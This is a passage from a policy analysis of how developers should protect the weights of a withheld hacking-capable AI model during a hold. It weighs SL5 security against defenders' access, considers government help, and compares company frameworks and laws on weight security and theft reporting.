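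The most serious drawback of raising security during a hold may be its effect on the defenders. The SL5 draft bans all connections between the protected network and the outside world. It was written for a company that uses its best model mainly to automate its own research, whereas the benefit of a programme like Glasswing comes from outsiders using the model over the internet. A developer that adopted SL5 in full would have to end that access. It could still run the model on partners' software itself and send them the results, but banks and power companies would then have to hand over private code, and the developer's staff would have to do the work.

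In the worked example, a six-month hold at a theft rate of 0.5 averts 40 units of harm and adds 22.1 through theft. If stricter rules halved the theft rate, the added harm would fall to 11.8, about 10 units less. The rules would therefore be worthwhile only if they reduced the benefit of defenders' repairs by less than about a quarter. Cutting partners off entirely would probably reduce it by more than that. An enclave with a tight outbound limit and a monitored connection for partners would fall short of SL5, but it looks like the better choice during a hold.

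Partners would also face costs. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that governments require anyone with privileged access to a model to protect that access in proportion to the harm a compromise could do. Such a requirement would have helped with the vendors in April. But a large bank could meet it far more easily than a hospital or a volunteer open-source project, and the latter two are among the defenders that most need help.

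### The case for government help

Rosen argues that companies face intelligence services without the information or tools that governments use against those services. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino recommend that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and their data centres, looking for signs of attack on a voluntary basis. They also want the government to speed up technical standards for highly secure data centres and run a small pilot with industry to test how practical and expensive it is to run a model under advanced protection. The pilot would help answer a question Thiergart raised in her talk, whether a company can serve a model at all under SL5.

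Of these proposals, only the NSA's help with detection could plausibly start during a hold. An agency that already watches a foreign hacking group may recognise the group's methods in a company's records when the company cannot. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that the government has intelligence and long experience of cybersecurity that developers lack.

Others want more than advice. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that SL5 is available if the country needs it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government should treat these companies' security as its own responsibility, not a private business decision. This argument is strong for a withheld hacking model, because most victims of a theft would have no say in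 how much the company spends on security.

Government help has drawbacks too. The NSA lost control of its own hacking tools in 2016, so its involvement doesn't guarantee security. It was also using Mythos Preview for its own purposes while Anthropic was fighting the government in court, and a company in such a dispute may hesitate to let the agency see into its network. In a report on regulation, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. A rule that applied only to the few companies withholding such models would largely avoid excluding small firms.

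### What the rules require

A developer that withholds a dangerous model has both voluntary commitments and legal duties, but few of them specify how well it must protect the model's weights.

| Rule | What it requires for withheld weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Mainly disclosure, through a roadmap and risk reports |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Protection during development of a "Critical" model, at no publicly specified level |
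| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A recommended level of protection, roughly SL2 for hacking ability |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Adequate" protection; the code covers at least non-state attackers and insiders |

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. The May 2025 version set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying one, which matters for a hold because a withheld model is in storage the whole time. If a model needed ASL-3 security, the company had to be highly protected against non-state attackers trying to steal the weights. Earlier versions also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason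 for rewriting the policy in February 2026 was that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic alone slowed down to put protections in place.

That reasoning is weaker for theft than for other dangers, because a company that hurries ahead with poor security may lose its model to the rival it fears. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own goals, and rules for risk reports and their outside review.

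OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers unreleased ones, as the Astra case showed, so it suits a hold better than most such rules. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details of the required measures vague or missing. The rule also applies only if OpenAI has tested a model, or has at least predicted that it will reach the Critical threshold.

Google DeepMind links its security levels directly to RAND's. The September 2025 version of its framework recommends protection in line with SL2 for a model that gives substantial help with hacking, and reserves higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Judged on hacking ability alone, a model like Mythos would need less protection under this framework than Anthropic and OpenAI already have.

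California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must then follow it, which makes their commitments legally binding. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by publishing and following a weak framework. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks.

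The EU comes closest to a general duty of protection. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the machines they run on. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 must name the attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others they expect. A developer that expects a state to try to steal its model should therefore plan for that, but each developer judges for itself whether to expect it. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so it is less clear that they cover one like Model 2, which only the company's own staff use.

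The rules also differ on whether the developer must report a theft. Under SB 53, copying the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and a spy who quietly uses a stolen model may cause neither for a long time. The European code treats the copying itself as serious and requires a first report within five days. Anthropic's June proposal would also require developers to report any unauthorised copying, but within 15 days, nearly a quarter of a nine-week hold. Under all three, the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the theft or has good reason to suspect it.
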